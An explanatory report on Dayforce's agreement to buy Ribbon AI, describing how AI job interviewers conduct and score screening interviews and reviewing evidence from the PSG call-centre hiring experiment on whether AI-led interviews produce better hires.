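# Dayforce's Acquisition of Ribbon AI and the Use of AI Job Interviewers

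## What has Dayforce agreed to buy?

Ribbon AI, a Toronto company, sells an AI interviewer, which is software that holds spoken job interviews, asking questions and follow-ups without a human interviewer. Ribbon markets it mainly to employers in industries with high staff turnover, who use it for an applicant's first interview. On 23 October 2026 Dayforce (2026), which sells payroll and personnel management software, announced that it had signed an agreement to buy Ribbon.

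Once the deal closes, Dayforce intends to build Ribbon's technology into a new product, Dayforce Agentic Recruiting. "Agentic recruiting" is the industry's name for software that carries out recruiting steps itself, such as finding, contacting, interviewing and scheduling applicants. It is a loosely defined marketing term, and other vendors use similar language. Workday, a competitor, advertises "AI-powered agents" for hiring. According to *Dayforce to buy Ribbon AI for recruiting technology* (Sugue, 2026), the combined Dayforce system will handle finding, screening, evaluating and contacting candidates in a single workflow.

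Riehl (2026), in *Dayforce to acquire Ribbon AI to bolster AI recruitment capabilities*, noted that Dayforce did not disclose the price or a completion date. As of 6 December 2026, no notice of completion had appeared. Dayforce will not own Ribbon AI until the deal closes, so the joint product is still a plan, and Dayforce has published no timetable for it.

### The buyer

Dayforce sells human capital management (HCM) software, which handles payroll, working time, personnel records, recruiting and related tasks in one system. A restaurant chain might use such a system to plan shifts, record the hours each cook works and pay the cooks at the end of the week. The company has headquarters in Minneapolis and Toronto, and David Ossip is its founder and chief executive. It was called Ceridian until early 2024, according to HR Grapevine's *Dayforce agrees $12.3bn deal to become private company through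 Thoma Bravo* (2025). In 2024 it had about 9,600 employees and revenue of US$1.76 billion.

Dayforce was itself acquired less than nine months before it agreed to buy Ribbon. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo agreed to buy Dayforce on 21 August 2025, stockholders approved the sale that November, and the purchase closed on 4 February 2026 for about US$12.3 billion (Thoma Bravo, 2026). Stockholders received US$70 in cash for each share, and the shares stopped trading in New York and Toronto. Because Dayforce no longer has public shareholders who would expect to see what it paid, the price of Ribbon may never be disclosed.

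Dayforce was already working on recruiting software. Mercer's *Market Brief* (2025), a consultancy's account of Dayforce's 2025 customer conference, lists AI agents for recruiting, onboarding, time off and performance among the products shown. It also warns that customers were finding it hard to keep up with the number of new features, which is a fair caution about any plan to add several more. When Dayforce launched its Strategic Workforce Planning software, it said that its recent purchase of Agentnoon, a small workforce-planning company, had brought the release forward. This is a single precedent by the company's own account, but it makes the plan for Ribbon look like an established habit. Competitors also buy such firms. In August 2025, Workday agreed to acquire Paradox, which makes conversational software for job applicants (Workday, 2025).

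### The company it is buying

Arsham Ghahramani and Dave Vu founded Ribbon after working together at Ezra, a cancer-screening company. Ghahramani, the chief executive, has a doctorate in AI with a focus on cancer research and previously worked on recommendation systems at Amazon, according to Radical Talks (2026), a podcast from one of Ribbon's investors. Vu, the chief operating officer, ran hiring and personnel at Ezra. In HR Brew's *AI-powered interviewing startup aims to improve hiring outcomes and the candidate experience* (2025), Ghahramani traced the idea for Ribbon to their time at Ezra, when the company was growing fast and they had to hire many people quickly.

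HR Brew dates the company's start to 2023, and Riehl dates it to 2022. Neither explains the date, and the two years may refer to different events, such as the start of work and the company's registration.

On 31 March 2025 Ribbon announced that it had raised US$8.2 million. Torys' *Ribbon AI raising US$8.2 million* (2025), a law firm's notice, lists Radical Ventures as the main investor and Social Leverage, Cadenza Ventures and GD1 as participants. Sources disagree on the type of round. Decoder, a Canadian news digest, calls it seed funding, the usual term for a start-up's first substantial outside money. Howie Town's *Ribbon AI*, an undated newsletter post by an investor at Social Leverage, calls it a Series A, the round that normally follows, and says Social Leverage led a seed round some years before. Town is probably right, since Social Leverage took part in both rounds, and in that case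 Ribbon had raised somewhat more than US$8.2 million in all. The Radical podcast put the total at "$8M+ to date" in February 2026, so Ribbon seems not to have raised another large round in between.

Ribbon had a team of six at the time, according to Decoder, and Ghahramani planned to expand it to 14. Dayforce gave no current headcount when it announced the deal. In *Ribbon and the Voice AI Opportunity*, Basu attributed Radical's investment to recent advances in how quickly AI models respond to speech and how well they understand it. Older telephone systems reacted to keywords and could not hold a conversation.

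Ribbon sought customers that hire constantly. Ghahramani (2025), in *Hiring is broken. Ribbon is fixing it*, named manufacturing, airports and restaurants, and HR Brew's report adds healthcare, food service and retail. Employers in these high-volume fields must screen many applicants quickly, and, as Sugue observes, a delay in screening can leave a vacancy open. Early customers included LAZ Parking, Fuze HR and First Brands Group.

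In 2025, Ghahramani wanted Ribbon to do more than conduct interviews. He told HR Brew that a factory worker is unlikely to fill out a full professional profile, but that Ribbon could turn a five-minute spoken interview into one that the worker could use to look for other jobs. He compared the result to LinkedIn "but for everyone". Dayforce didn't mention these profiles when it announced the acquisition. Its plans concern tools for employers, and it is unclear whether applicants will get profiles of their own.

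### Where Ribbon's products fit in the hiring process

A warehouse that needs fifty packers, for example, advertises the jobs and stores the applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that also records each applicant's progress. A recruiter then holds screening interviews, which are short early interviews that decide which applicants go on to the next stage. For a packing job, they might cover experience, available hours and the ability to get to the site. Applicants who pass may meet a manager or take a test. The warehouse then makes its offers, and the new packers start work after the usual checks and paperwork. During hiring, recruiters may also look for people who have not applied, which is called sourcing.

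Ribbon's products cover some of these steps and leave others alone:

| Step | What Ribbon offers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Searches of the employer's existing records for suitable people; messages to them by SMS, WhatsApp and email |
| Advertisement | No product announced |
| Application | No product announced |
| Screening interview | The AI interviewer, with a score and a summary for the recruiter |
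| Further interviews or tests | A scheduling agent, not yet finished |
| Offer | No product announced |
| Start | No product announced; Dayforce's HCM software handles pay and records |

Decoder reported in 2025 that Ribbon was already piloting AI agents for scheduling and messaging, but in October 2026 Dayforce described the scheduling agent as "nearing completion". A customer evaluating the combined product should treat that agent as promised but not yet delivered.

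Ribbon changes screening the most. LAZ Parking used to have a team for telephone screening, and Ghahramani claims that the software cut the wait for an interview there from about 48 hours to under five minutes, because applicants no longer need a recruiter to find a free slot. Ghahramani also argued to HR Brew that no company relying on human interviewers can interview every applicant, so most employers reject some people based on a form or a résumé. An AI interviewer removes that limit. The warehouse could interview all of its applicants, at night if they preferred.

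Both companies stress that people stay in charge. Ghahramani wrote that Ribbon's technology does not make final hiring decisions, and Ossip spoke of recruiters "making the decisions that matter". This is accurate about the last step but less reassuring about the screening interview, which is meant to stop some applicants from going further. According to Decoder, Ribbon's software ranks candidates, and it is marketed as a way for recruiters to spend their time on the stronger ones. If the warehouse receives 600 applications and its recruiter reads only the top 100 interview summaries, a human still makes every final decision, but 500 people lose their chance because of a score that no human checked. Whether this happens depends on how each employer uses the ranking, which neither company has described in public.

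Dayforce also says that Ribbon helps to create "a more structured and job-relevant assessment process". In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and rates them all by the same criteria, whereas in an unstructured one the interviewer chats freely and forms an impression. Ribbon's software generates its questions and a scoring rubric (a list of criteria, with descriptions of weak and strong answers) from the job description and relevant past interviews, which helps to make interviews consistent. It also asks follow-up questions that depend on the applicant's answers, so interviews can differ. "More structured" is therefore a defensible description, provided the comparison is with an informal telephone call.

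HR Brew reported that in 2025 Ribbon worked with 45 commercial applicant tracking systems, including those of Workday, Lever, Greenhouse and BambooHR. Many of Ribbon's customers presumably keep their job applications in software that competes with Dayforce's. Dayforce has promised to integrate Ribbon into its own product but has not said how long Ribbon will stay connected to the other systems.

### What the usage figures can show

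To support its description of Ribbon as "proven at scale," Dayforce claims hundreds of customers and more than one million completed interviews. It also says Ribbon has tested its candidate search on as many as 30 million people in a single applicant tracking system, and that about 90% of customers use the recommended default configuration. These figures come from the companies themselves.

These figures show that the product exists and that employers use it on real applicants, which is more than many AI start-ups can show, but they are too rounded to show whether Ribbon is growing. In a post from the time of the 2025 funding round, the investor already mentioned recruiters at 400 companies, and "hundreds of customers" in October 2026 could mean 300 or 900. Radical Talks used the phrase "over one million interviews" in February 2026, eight months before Dayforce used nearly the same one.

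A million interviews is also less than it sounds. If each took five minutes, the length HR Brew mentions, they would total about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for some forty recruiters who did nothing but interview. The average across 400 customers is 2,500 interviews each.

The 30 million figure comes from a test of search software on one very large database, not from interviews. Dayforce did not report how many of those people received a message or a job. The 90% figure, which Dayforce offers as a sign that the product is easy to set up, may matter more than the company suggests. If the figure is right, most employers have accepted Ribbon's choices about how to run the interview, and a flaw in the default settings would affect applicants at nearly all of them.

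None of these counts measures the quality of hiring, since an employer can complete many interviews with a poor method. Judging quality would require knowing how the people who passed the interview performed in the job, and whether a human interviewer would have picked better or worse people from the same applicants. Strong applicants whom the software rejected are the hardest to count, because the employer never sees them work. The counts also don't address applicants' complaints. Riehl notes that some applicants find an interview with software dehumanising.

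Ribbon has published one figure on results. According to Ghahramani, people whom First Brands Group hired through Ribbon's interviews had about 15% higher retention after their first month. He did not report how many people this covered or whom he compared them with. It is also unclear whether the 15% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If 80% of new workers normally stay for a month, the first would mean 92% and the second 95%. An employer that brings in new interview software may also change its pay, advertising or training at the same time, and any of these changes could raise retention.

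## How does an AI interviewer run and score an interview?

A typical AI interviewer is a chain of programs. Speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the text and writes the next question, and speech synthesis voices it. After the call, a language model scores the transcript and a recruiter receives the result. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025) describes this design in Zara, an interviewer built by the recruitment platform micro1. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a similar one at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment contractor that used it to fill call-centre jobs in the Philippines.

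Ribbon has published a good deal about what employers can set and what recruiters see, but little about the underlying technology. Ribbon's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) names OpenAI as the supplier of its language models and lists no separate supplier for speech. Ribbon may run its own speech software, or it may use a single model that takes in and produces sound directly. The three-part chain is therefore only a reasonable guess about how Ribbon's system works.

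### Setting up the interview

The employer begins with a job description. Ribbon accepts a pasted description, a link to a job posting, a template or a job from a connected applicant tracking system. AI interview software then drafts the questions and the scoring rubric. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that micro1's software first derives a list of skills from the job description and then plans an opening question for each skill.

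Dayforce says the suggested scoring criteria draw on past interviews, but Ribbon's help page *Custom Scoring* mentions only the job description and the questions. Neither company has explained whose past interviews are used. If they include other customers' interviews, an employer could unknowingly adopt another company's idea of a good answer.

The employer can edit all of this before publishing. A recruitment interview has five questions by default, according to Ribbon's *Interview Flows*, and the employer can reorder them or write new ones. Ribbon's *Interview Settings* and Ribbon's page on voices describe many other choices:

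| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Language | 11, including English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Vietnamese |
| Voice | Eight, some of them only on certain plans |
| Pause before the AI replies | From 0.5 to 2 seconds |
| Response to answers | Validating, neutral or challenging |
| Promotion of the job | None, balanced or active |
| Consent screen | On or off |
| Further attempts | Allowed, with an optional limit, or not allowed |
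| Résumé | Required, optional or not collected |

Some of these settings could affect how well an applicant does. Ribbon suggests the challenging manner for senior roles and the validating one for entry-level jobs. An employer that switched between them halfway through a hiring round would be comparing scores from two different interviews. The roughly 90% of customers that use the recommended default configuration probably avoid this problem, although Dayforce did not say what that configuration contains.

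The drafting step can also introduce errors that are hard to notice. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, points out that a conversation can be fluent even when the questions are irrelevant to the job. Other vendors offer some protection against this. CareerPuck warns the employer if the planned questions cannot measure the chosen criteria, and TestGorilla's *Defining scoring criteria for custom AI interviews* tells employers to define a good answer to each question in advance.

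Next, the software invites people to interview. An employer can upload a list of names and email addresses, and Ribbon generates a single-use interview link for each person. With some applicant tracking systems, an invitation goes out automatically when an applicant reaches a certain stage. People can reply STOP to stop receiving Ribbon's text messages.

The employer can also invite people who have not applied for this job. Ribbon's *Search the talent you already paid to find* describes how recruiters can search past applicants' records by typing a plain description of the role, then filter the results by location or availability. Ribbon's *AI that finds candidates for you* advertises a wider search than the Dayforce announcement suggests, covering more than a billion profiles from over 30 sources. Past applicants' records can be out of date, since a forklift driver who applied three years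 ago may have moved or found other work. If the person replies, the interview can update the record.

### Holding the conversation

The applicant opens the link, completes a sound check and starts talking. The employer may require a camera. Ribbon says an interview typically takes around 20 minutes, while HR Brew mentioned five. At 20 minutes each, a million interviews would take about 333,000 hours instead of 83,000.

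Jabarian and Henkel describe the steps in each turn of the interview. The recognition software breaks the applicant's speech into phonetic units and infers the most likely sequence of words. The language model uses those words to select the next question or follow-up. The synthesis software then works out pronunciation, stress and pace before it generates the sound. Each step adds to the silence the applicant hears before the reply.

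In the PSG system, that silence averaged between 0.4 and 1.8 seconds. Jabarian and Henkel call this indistinguishable from human turn-taking, but they also write that a delay above one second breaks the flow of a conversation, and the slower end of the range exceeds that limit. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, counts an ordinary reply as late only from 2.75 seconds.

Faster software would not remove the whole delay, because the interviewer must also work out whether the applicant has finished. People pause in the middle of answers, especially when trying to remember something. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measured pauses within speakers' turns in recordings of Turkish speech and found a median of 0.50 seconds. A system that waited for a fixed period of silence had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to limit its interruptions to 10% of the pauses. Adding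 a language model that judged from the words whether the speaker had finished shortened the wait by only about a tenth of a second.

Ribbon's shortest setting is 0.5 seconds. If the software simply replied after that much silence, and applicants paused as those Turkish speakers did, it would interrupt about half of their pauses. Ribbon may well use a more sophisticated method, but it describes the two-second setting as more natural, which fits the Turkish result.

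Commercial voice models still make this mistake often. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested several on speech with natural hesitations. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime interrupted users in 13.5% of turns and Ultravox in 47.9%. An interruption does more harm in a job interview than in most calls because the applicant may drop the rest of an answer, which then won't appear in the transcript.

Researchers are trying to get around the problem with full-duplex systems, which keep receiving sound while they speak. According to *TASTE2* (2026), a common benchmark tests whether these systems wait through a pause, give brief signals of attention, reply promptly at the end of a turn and stop when the user breaks in. Faster systems can be less accurate. In a comparison that *Voice Agents* (2026) cites, a full-duplex system responded in 0.648 seconds and got 85.56% of its tasks right, whereas a conventional chain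 took 2.77 seconds and got 91.33% right. The tasks involved operating software, so the figures may not carry over to interviews. Chains can be fast too. *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports an average delay of 0.625 seconds for a chain with an added turn-taking module.

Noise and accents can also cause speech recognition errors. If a lorry passes while an applicant is naming a former employer, the software may write down the wrong name, and the language model will base its next question on it. PSG's vendor trained its recognition software for Filipino-accented English, but noisy mobile connections were still a problem. The voice agent had technical difficulties of some kind in 7% of PSG's AI interviews.

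Speech recognition may affect the quality of an interview more than the language model or the voice does, because later steps inherit the recogniser's errors. Allbert and colleagues concluded that it does, but their figures don't establish this. They compared five combinations of software in over 5,000 interviews. Google's recogniser did better on average than OpenAI's Whisper, but two of the three combinations that used Google's also had a newer language model. In the one pair that differed only in the recogniser, Whisper scored slightly higher for conversational quality (8.35 against 8.32 out of 10), and applicants rated the two equally. The quality scores also came from a language model that read the transcripts without access to the audio, so it would have had difficulty noticing transcription errors.

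An AI interviewer can also invent facts. A language model produces plausible text, so if an applicant asks about overtime pay, it may name a rate that the employer has never offered. Jabarian and Henkel list this as a legal risk. The PSG system gave the model the relevant job description at every turn and blocked replies that strayed off topic or broke the rules. Ribbon lets employers add standing instructions, and one of its samples tells the AI to say that salary will be discussed in later rounds. Such instructions should help, but a model can fail to follow them, and an AI set to actively promote the job has more occasions to make promises.

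### Choosing the next question

A human interviewer with a rubric in mind notices what an applicant has not yet covered. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes a text-based research system that makes this process explicit, with one language model as the interviewer and another as the judge. The judge uses the résumé to estimate the probability that the applicant's ability is low, medium or high on each criterion in the rubric, then revises these probabilities after every answer.

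The size of a revision measures how much an answer changed the judge's assessment of the applicant. For one criterion, it is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. For example, if an answer moves the probabilities of low, medium and high from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the changes are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the revision is 0.3. An answer that adds no information should produce a revision near zero. Over 180 simulated interviews, the average revision across all criteria fell from 0.062 after the first answer to 0.021 after the twelfth, so the judge's probabilities were stabilizing.

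Each simulated applicant had one of six hidden ability profiles, and the final probabilities pointed to the correct one in 76.1% of cases. Using the résumé alone gave 16.7%, no better than guessing at random. But GPT-5 played the applicant, the interviewer and the judge, and real applicants ramble, misremember and misunderstand questions in ways that a simulated one may not.

Stuart and colleagues also compared interviewers in a smaller test. Those that could see the rubric drew out clearly more information than those that could not. Also showing interviewers the judge's current probabilities made little difference, possibly because they could work out from the conversation what was still missing. The rubric and the transcript so far may therefore be enough for a commercial product to choose a good follow-up question.

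Ribbon has not published how its system selects follow-up questions. The PSG interviewer and the human recruiters used the same structured guide, which left room for follow-ups. In the 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel call the result "controlled variance", meaning that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still responded to the individual applicant. This suggests that an interview can include follow-ups and remain structured, at least with one vendor's system and for one type of job.

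### Scoring the transcript

After the interview, Ribbon's software reads the whole transcript and scores it against each criterion, giving a reason and highlighting supporting quotations. *Custom Scoring* lists three default criteria, each scored out of five: communication, enthusiasm and motivation, and skills and experience. Elsewhere, the page gives "General assessment" and "Language proficiency" as defaults, so it may describe two versions of the product.

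An employer can add its own criteria and describe how the AI should judge them. Ribbon recommends three to five criteria. Each can be scored from one to five, as a percentage, or as a yes or no, which is meant for requirements that an applicant must meet. The employer can later change the criteria and rescore every completed interview. This is useful for fixing a badly worded rubric, but it also lets an employer who has seen the results adjust the rubric until a favoured applicant ranks first.

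Ribbon's scoring page doesn't explain how several scores become one rank or mention any weights. Some other vendors let employers weight the criteria. micro1's report includes a rating for each skill and a combined score from 0 to 100. Aka and colleagues note that the method of combining the ratings is proprietary.

This example is invented and does not reproduce Ribbon's scoring formula. A warehouse needs packers for the night shift and scores applicants from 1 to 5 on experience, availability and safety. The AI asks an applicant about her previous work and the hours she can work. She replies, "I packed orders at a depot for two years, and I can do nights." Her answer covers experience and availability but not safety, so the AI asks how she handled heavy boxes. She says she tested the weight first and called a colleague if a box was too heavy.

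Now suppose that the recognition software makes one mistake and writes "can't" for "can":

| Criterion | Weight | Score from the correct transcript | Score with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing experience | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Available for nights | 30% | 5 | 1 |
| Safe handling | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| **Weighted score** | | **4.3** | **3.1** |

The correct score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.3. With the error, the middle term falls from 1.5 to 0.3 and the total to 3.1. Some products turn such totals into advice. Crosschq, for example, lets an employer set the scores that separate "Not Recommended", "Neutral" and "Recommended". If the warehouse had required 3.5 for a recommendation, a single mistaken word would have kept the applicant from being recommended. If it had instead made night work a yes/no requirement, the error would have made her fail it no matter how well she answered the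 other questions.

The recruiter would not spot the mistake from the supporting quotation, because the software takes it from the transcript. She would read "I can't do nights" as the applicant's own words and think the low score made sense. If the AI interviewer had asked a follow-up such as "So nights wouldn't work for you?", the applicant could probably have corrected the mistake during the call.

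A language model's judgement can be inconsistent even when the transcript is perfect. Stuart and colleagues tested this by having an applicant repeat information the model already had, which should not have changed its probabilities. When the model assessed the applicant afresh each time, it failed every test because at least one probability moved by more than four percentage points. When they also gave the model its previous probabilities, it passed 87% of the tests.

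### What the recruiter receives

Ribbon's *Candidate Management* describes a page for each applicant that contains the recording, a timestamped transcript, the scores and a summary. The summary covers background, motivation, skills, practical matters such as availability and expected pay, and the questions the applicant asked. It also suggests topics for the next interview. Recruiters can compare several applicants side by side, vote on them and export the data. The page also shows any integrity flags, which mark possible cheating. Ribbon does not reject anyone because of these flags.

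In the warehouse example, a recruiter could click the highlighted quotation, hear the applicant say "can" and correct the mistake. The feature helps only if recruiters use it. At micro1, recruiters also received a link to the video and full transcript, which Aka and colleagues report they typically did not open. Ribbon's customers may be more diligent, but a recruiter who bought the software to save time has little reason to replay a 20-minute interview whose summary looks clear.

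Ribbon can also send the results straight to the applicant tracking system. Ribbon's *AI interview compliance* (2026) says the contents depend on the system. With JazzHR, for instance, Ribbon adds a note with the scores, summary, transcript and a link to the recording. According to the same article, some connections support "automated stage movement or disposition". A disposition is the recorded outcome of an application, which can be a rejection. The article does not explain what triggers these changes, so a customer should ask whether a score alone can trigger them.

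According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Ribbon typically keeps recordings and transcripts for up to 24 months, unless the customer or the applicant asks for earlier deletion. The policy gives no separate period for scores. The employer controls any copies in its tracking system or in exported files, and deleting Ribbon's copy would not necessarily remove them.

### One-way interviews and the scoring of faces and voices

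The one-way recorded interview, also called an asynchronous interview, is an older format that avoids many of the difficulties of live speech. Each applicant records answers to the same fixed questions, and nobody responds. The software therefore doesn't have to manage turn-taking or process answers immediately. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) observes that this format is replacing traditional face-to-face interviews and that employers now widely use AI to assess the answers.

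The drawback of a one-way interview is that nobody can ask follow-up questions. In the warehouse example, a one-way interview with the same opening question would have ended before the applicant mentioned heavy boxes. If the software gave her a 1 for safety because it found no evidence, her total would be 3.7 instead of 4.3, even though she knew how to handle heavy boxes. A fixed question about safety would have solved this, but the employer would have had to think of it in advance. A transcription error is equally harmful in either format if software scores the text.

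AI interviewers like Ribbon's also differ from earlier systems in what they score. Aka and colleagues cite research from 2016 and 2022 in which software analysed non-verbal cues in video interviews along with the applicants' words. Some new products still do this. *PolyInterview* (2026), a platform for practising interviews, uses an AI model to analyse non-verbal behaviour and a speech service to assess pronunciation. Feedback on eye contact may help someone practising, but poor eye contact is harder to justify as a reason to reject an applicant for a packing job.

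Ribbon evaluates applicants from transcripts, so a smile or a flat tone of voice should not affect the score directly. Its video checks look at gaze, but only for signs of cheating. The way a person speaks still affects the transcript. If the speech recogniser handles an applicant's accent badly, their answers will appear muddled, and a talkative applicant gives the model more text in which to find strengths. Ribbon's default score for enthusiasm is an odd fit for this method, since people mostly hear enthusiasm in a voice and the software has to judge it from words alone.

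## Do AI-led interviews lead to better hires?

The best evidence comes from PSG Global Solutions, the recruitment contractor in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel compared PSG's AI interviewer with its human recruiters on tens of thousands of real job applications. The AI interviewer led to more hires, and the new workers were about as good. Two smaller experiments at micro1 suggest that reports from AI interviews also help recruiters choose software engineers. None of the three studies tested Ribbon.

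### The experiment at PSG

PSG recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. The jobs pay roughly US$280 to US$435 a month and require good English and a willingness to work changing shifts. By some estimates, up to 60% of call-centre workers leave each year, so PSG hires constantly, as many of Ribbon's customers do.

Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, of which 67,056 qualified for an interview. A computer randomly assigned 40,103 of these to the AI interviewer, 13,557 to human recruiters, and 13,396 to a group in which applicants could choose between the two. PSG set the proportions. Because the assignment was random, a large difference in results between the first two groups should come from the interviewer, not the applicants.

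The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and a full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results, rated the interview from 1 to 3 and decided whether to offer a job. PSG's software made none of these decisions. Ribbon's goes further by scoring and ranking applicants.

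*Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) reports an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel. They submitted its design to a public registry the day before it began, and the registry published the design on 10 March. They listed offers, job starts and retention among the main outcomes in advance, so they could not pick the most flattering measures afterwards. The plan did not include their analyses of test scores, because they did not yet know whether PSG would share the scores.

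In a survey after the experiment, 61% of PSG's recruiters predicted that AI-led interviews would be of lower quality. For people interviewed by the AI, 48% expected worse retention and 13% expected better.

### More hires, and about as good

The main comparison covers everyone in the two groups, including applicants who never finished an interview. The lower rows of the table narrow it to people who got further:

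| Outcome | Human recruiter | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All applicants** | 13,557 | 40,103 | |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |
| **Applicants who accepted an offer** | 1,104 | 3,604 | |
| Started the job | 68.75% | 73.14% | +6% |
| Still employed after a month | 56.52% | 60.07% | +6% |
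| **Applicants who started the job** | 763 | 2,653 | |
| Still employed after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% | 0% |

The gain looks less impressive in absolute terms than in relative terms. About 54 of every 1,000 applicants in the AI group were hired and still working a month after starting, eight more than the 46 per 1,000 for human recruiters. PSG is large enough that this difference gave the AI group about 320 more lasting hires than it would have had at the human recruiters' rate.

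The last row, calculated from Jabarian and Henkel's counts (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653), shows that people who started work were equally likely to last a month whether a human or the AI had interviewed them. The study is often misread on this point. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's own business school, reports that among people who started the job, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure applies to people who accepted an offer. The AI group's advantage arose earlier, because more of them received offers and fewer dropped out between acceptance and the first day. At PSG, that period includes background and medical checks, and some people don't turn up.

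The reasons for leaving were also alike. In each group, the employer initiated about 41% of departures, mostly for absence or failed performance checks. Empiricrafting's podcast episode on the study, *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, also highlights the similar rate of involuntary departures.

How useful these results are to an employer depends on how many people it needs. PSG has a steady demand for workers, and its recruiters judge each applicant against a minimum standard, so one more acceptable applicant usually means one more placement. A warehouse with fifty vacancies gains nothing from finding more acceptable applicants than it can employ, so the rows for people who accepted an offer are more relevant to it. If fifty people accepted and PSG's rates applied, about 37 would start work after AI interviews and 30 would still be there a month later, compared with 34 and 28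 after human interviews.

### Were the recruiters just kinder?

The extra offers are weak evidence on their own, because PSG's recruiters decided who received them and knew which applicants the AI had interviewed. The recruiters may have judged those applicants more leniently.

There are signs that recruiters judged applicants more leniently after AI interviews. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre in person, where recruiters had to record their ratings, the average interview score was 2.01 after AI interviews and 1.90 after human ones. The difference arose because recruiters gave the lowest score to only 15% of the people the AI had interviewed, compared with 28% of those they had interviewed themselves. The share of top scores hardly differed. Recruiters also wrote kinder comments about the AI group, even though that group did slightly worse on the English test, averaging 3.15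 out of 6 against 3.24, and about the same on the analytical one. Of the 61 recruiters who handled at least 25 applications of each kind, 69% made offers at a higher rate after AI interviews.

Outcomes after the offers are a better test. If the recruiters had merely let weaker applicants through, many of the extra offers should not have led to a job start or a month of employment. In the human group, 65% of offers led to a job start and 53% to a month of employment. At those rates, the AI group's ten extra offers per 1,000 applicants would have produced about seven more starts and five or six more people still at work after a month. The AI group actually had ten more starts and eight more people still at work after a month. So the extra offers do not seem to have gone to weaker applicants, and the AI group's offers may have been slightly better targeted overall.

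That second conclusion is shaky. Applicants who share a recruiter are all affected by that recruiter's habits, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unconnected people. Jabarian and Henkel allowed for this and adjusted for differences between applicants. Among people who had accepted an offer, the AI group's advantage was then 3.5 percentage points for job starts and 3.8 for retention. The standard errors, which measure how far such estimates typically stray by chance, were 2.2 and 2.1 points. Both effects could easily be due to chance because they are less than about twice their standard errors. The gains across all applicants hold up under the same adjustments.

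Good retention also doesn't rule out leniency as the cause of the extra hires. PSG's recruiters may have been too strict with the people they interviewed themselves, in which case asking them to lower their standard might have produced some of the same extra hires without AI. The experiment didn't test this, because it had no group in which recruiters applied a lower standard to human-led interviews.

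The experiment also changed whether the interviewer judged the applicant. Recruiters judged the human-led interviews they had held themselves, but took no part in the AI-led interviews they reviewed. An interviewer who was tired or quickly took a dislike to an applicant might mark down someone whom a fresh listener would pass. Part of the benefit could therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the applicant. PSG could have checked this by asking a second recruiter to review the human-led interviews.

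The extra hires still seem to have done the job properly. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report "no decline in the productivity of hired workers". Jabarian also told Chicago Booth that these workers performed well with customers, which answers the worry that AI interviews might favour people who are awkward with humans. The finding doesn't show that the workers were better, but employers who hire 18% more people from the same applicants would normally expect some loss of quality, and PSG's clients apparently saw none.

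### What the interviews brought out

Jabarian and Henkel believe the AI interviewer collected better information. They used a language model to classify the transcripts and found that 50% of AI-led interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics, compared with 25% of human-led ones. They labelled an interview "comprehensive" if it opened and closed naturally, covered at least eight topics and had an engaged applicant. The gap was much smaller on this measure, with 42% of AI-led interviews and 39% of human-led ones qualifying.

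They also examined how applicants spoke. In the human-led interviews, applicants were more likely to get an offer if the conversation had more exchanges and if they used a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences. They were less likely to get one if they asked many questions or often said things like "uh-huh" to show they were listening. AI-led interviews generally had more of the features associated with getting an offer and fewer of those associated with not getting one.

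This is suggestive, but a short interview can be a result of rejection as well as a cause, because recruiters tend to end an interview once they have decided against the applicant. PSG's recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. The AI did so in about 7%. Some of the AI group's extra offers may have gone to people whose interviews a recruiter would have ended early.

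The link between thorough interviews and offers is also weaker than it first appears. In the human group, applicants with a comprehensive interview were 34 percentage points more likely to receive an offer. After adjustment for test scores, the recruiter, the job and other differences, that fell to 9.5 points, with a standard error of 4.7, and the number of topics no longer had a clear effect. It is also hard to see why fewer questions from applicants should count as an improvement, since someone who asks about night shifts before accepting may be less likely to quit over them.

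Jabarian and Henkel's transcript comparison also covers the two groups unevenly. It uses 1,891 human-led interviews, about 14% of that group's applications, and about 27,300 AI-led interviews, about 68% of that group's. The comparison could be misleading if the human-led interviews with transcripts differed from the rest. The results for offers, job starts and retention cover everyone, so this problem does not affect them.

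Those results also include the 7% of AI interviews that had technical difficulties and another 5% in which the applicant refused to continue with an AI. A more reliable system might therefore improve on PSG's gains.

The 2026 revision puts more weight on the AI's consistency as the explanation. PSG's 131 recruiters worked from one guide, but each could depart from it in a different way. If an applicant's record contains little about her previous job, a reviewer can't easily tell whether she had little to say or the recruiter barely asked. An AI interviewer that asks everyone in much the same way removes some of this uncertainty.

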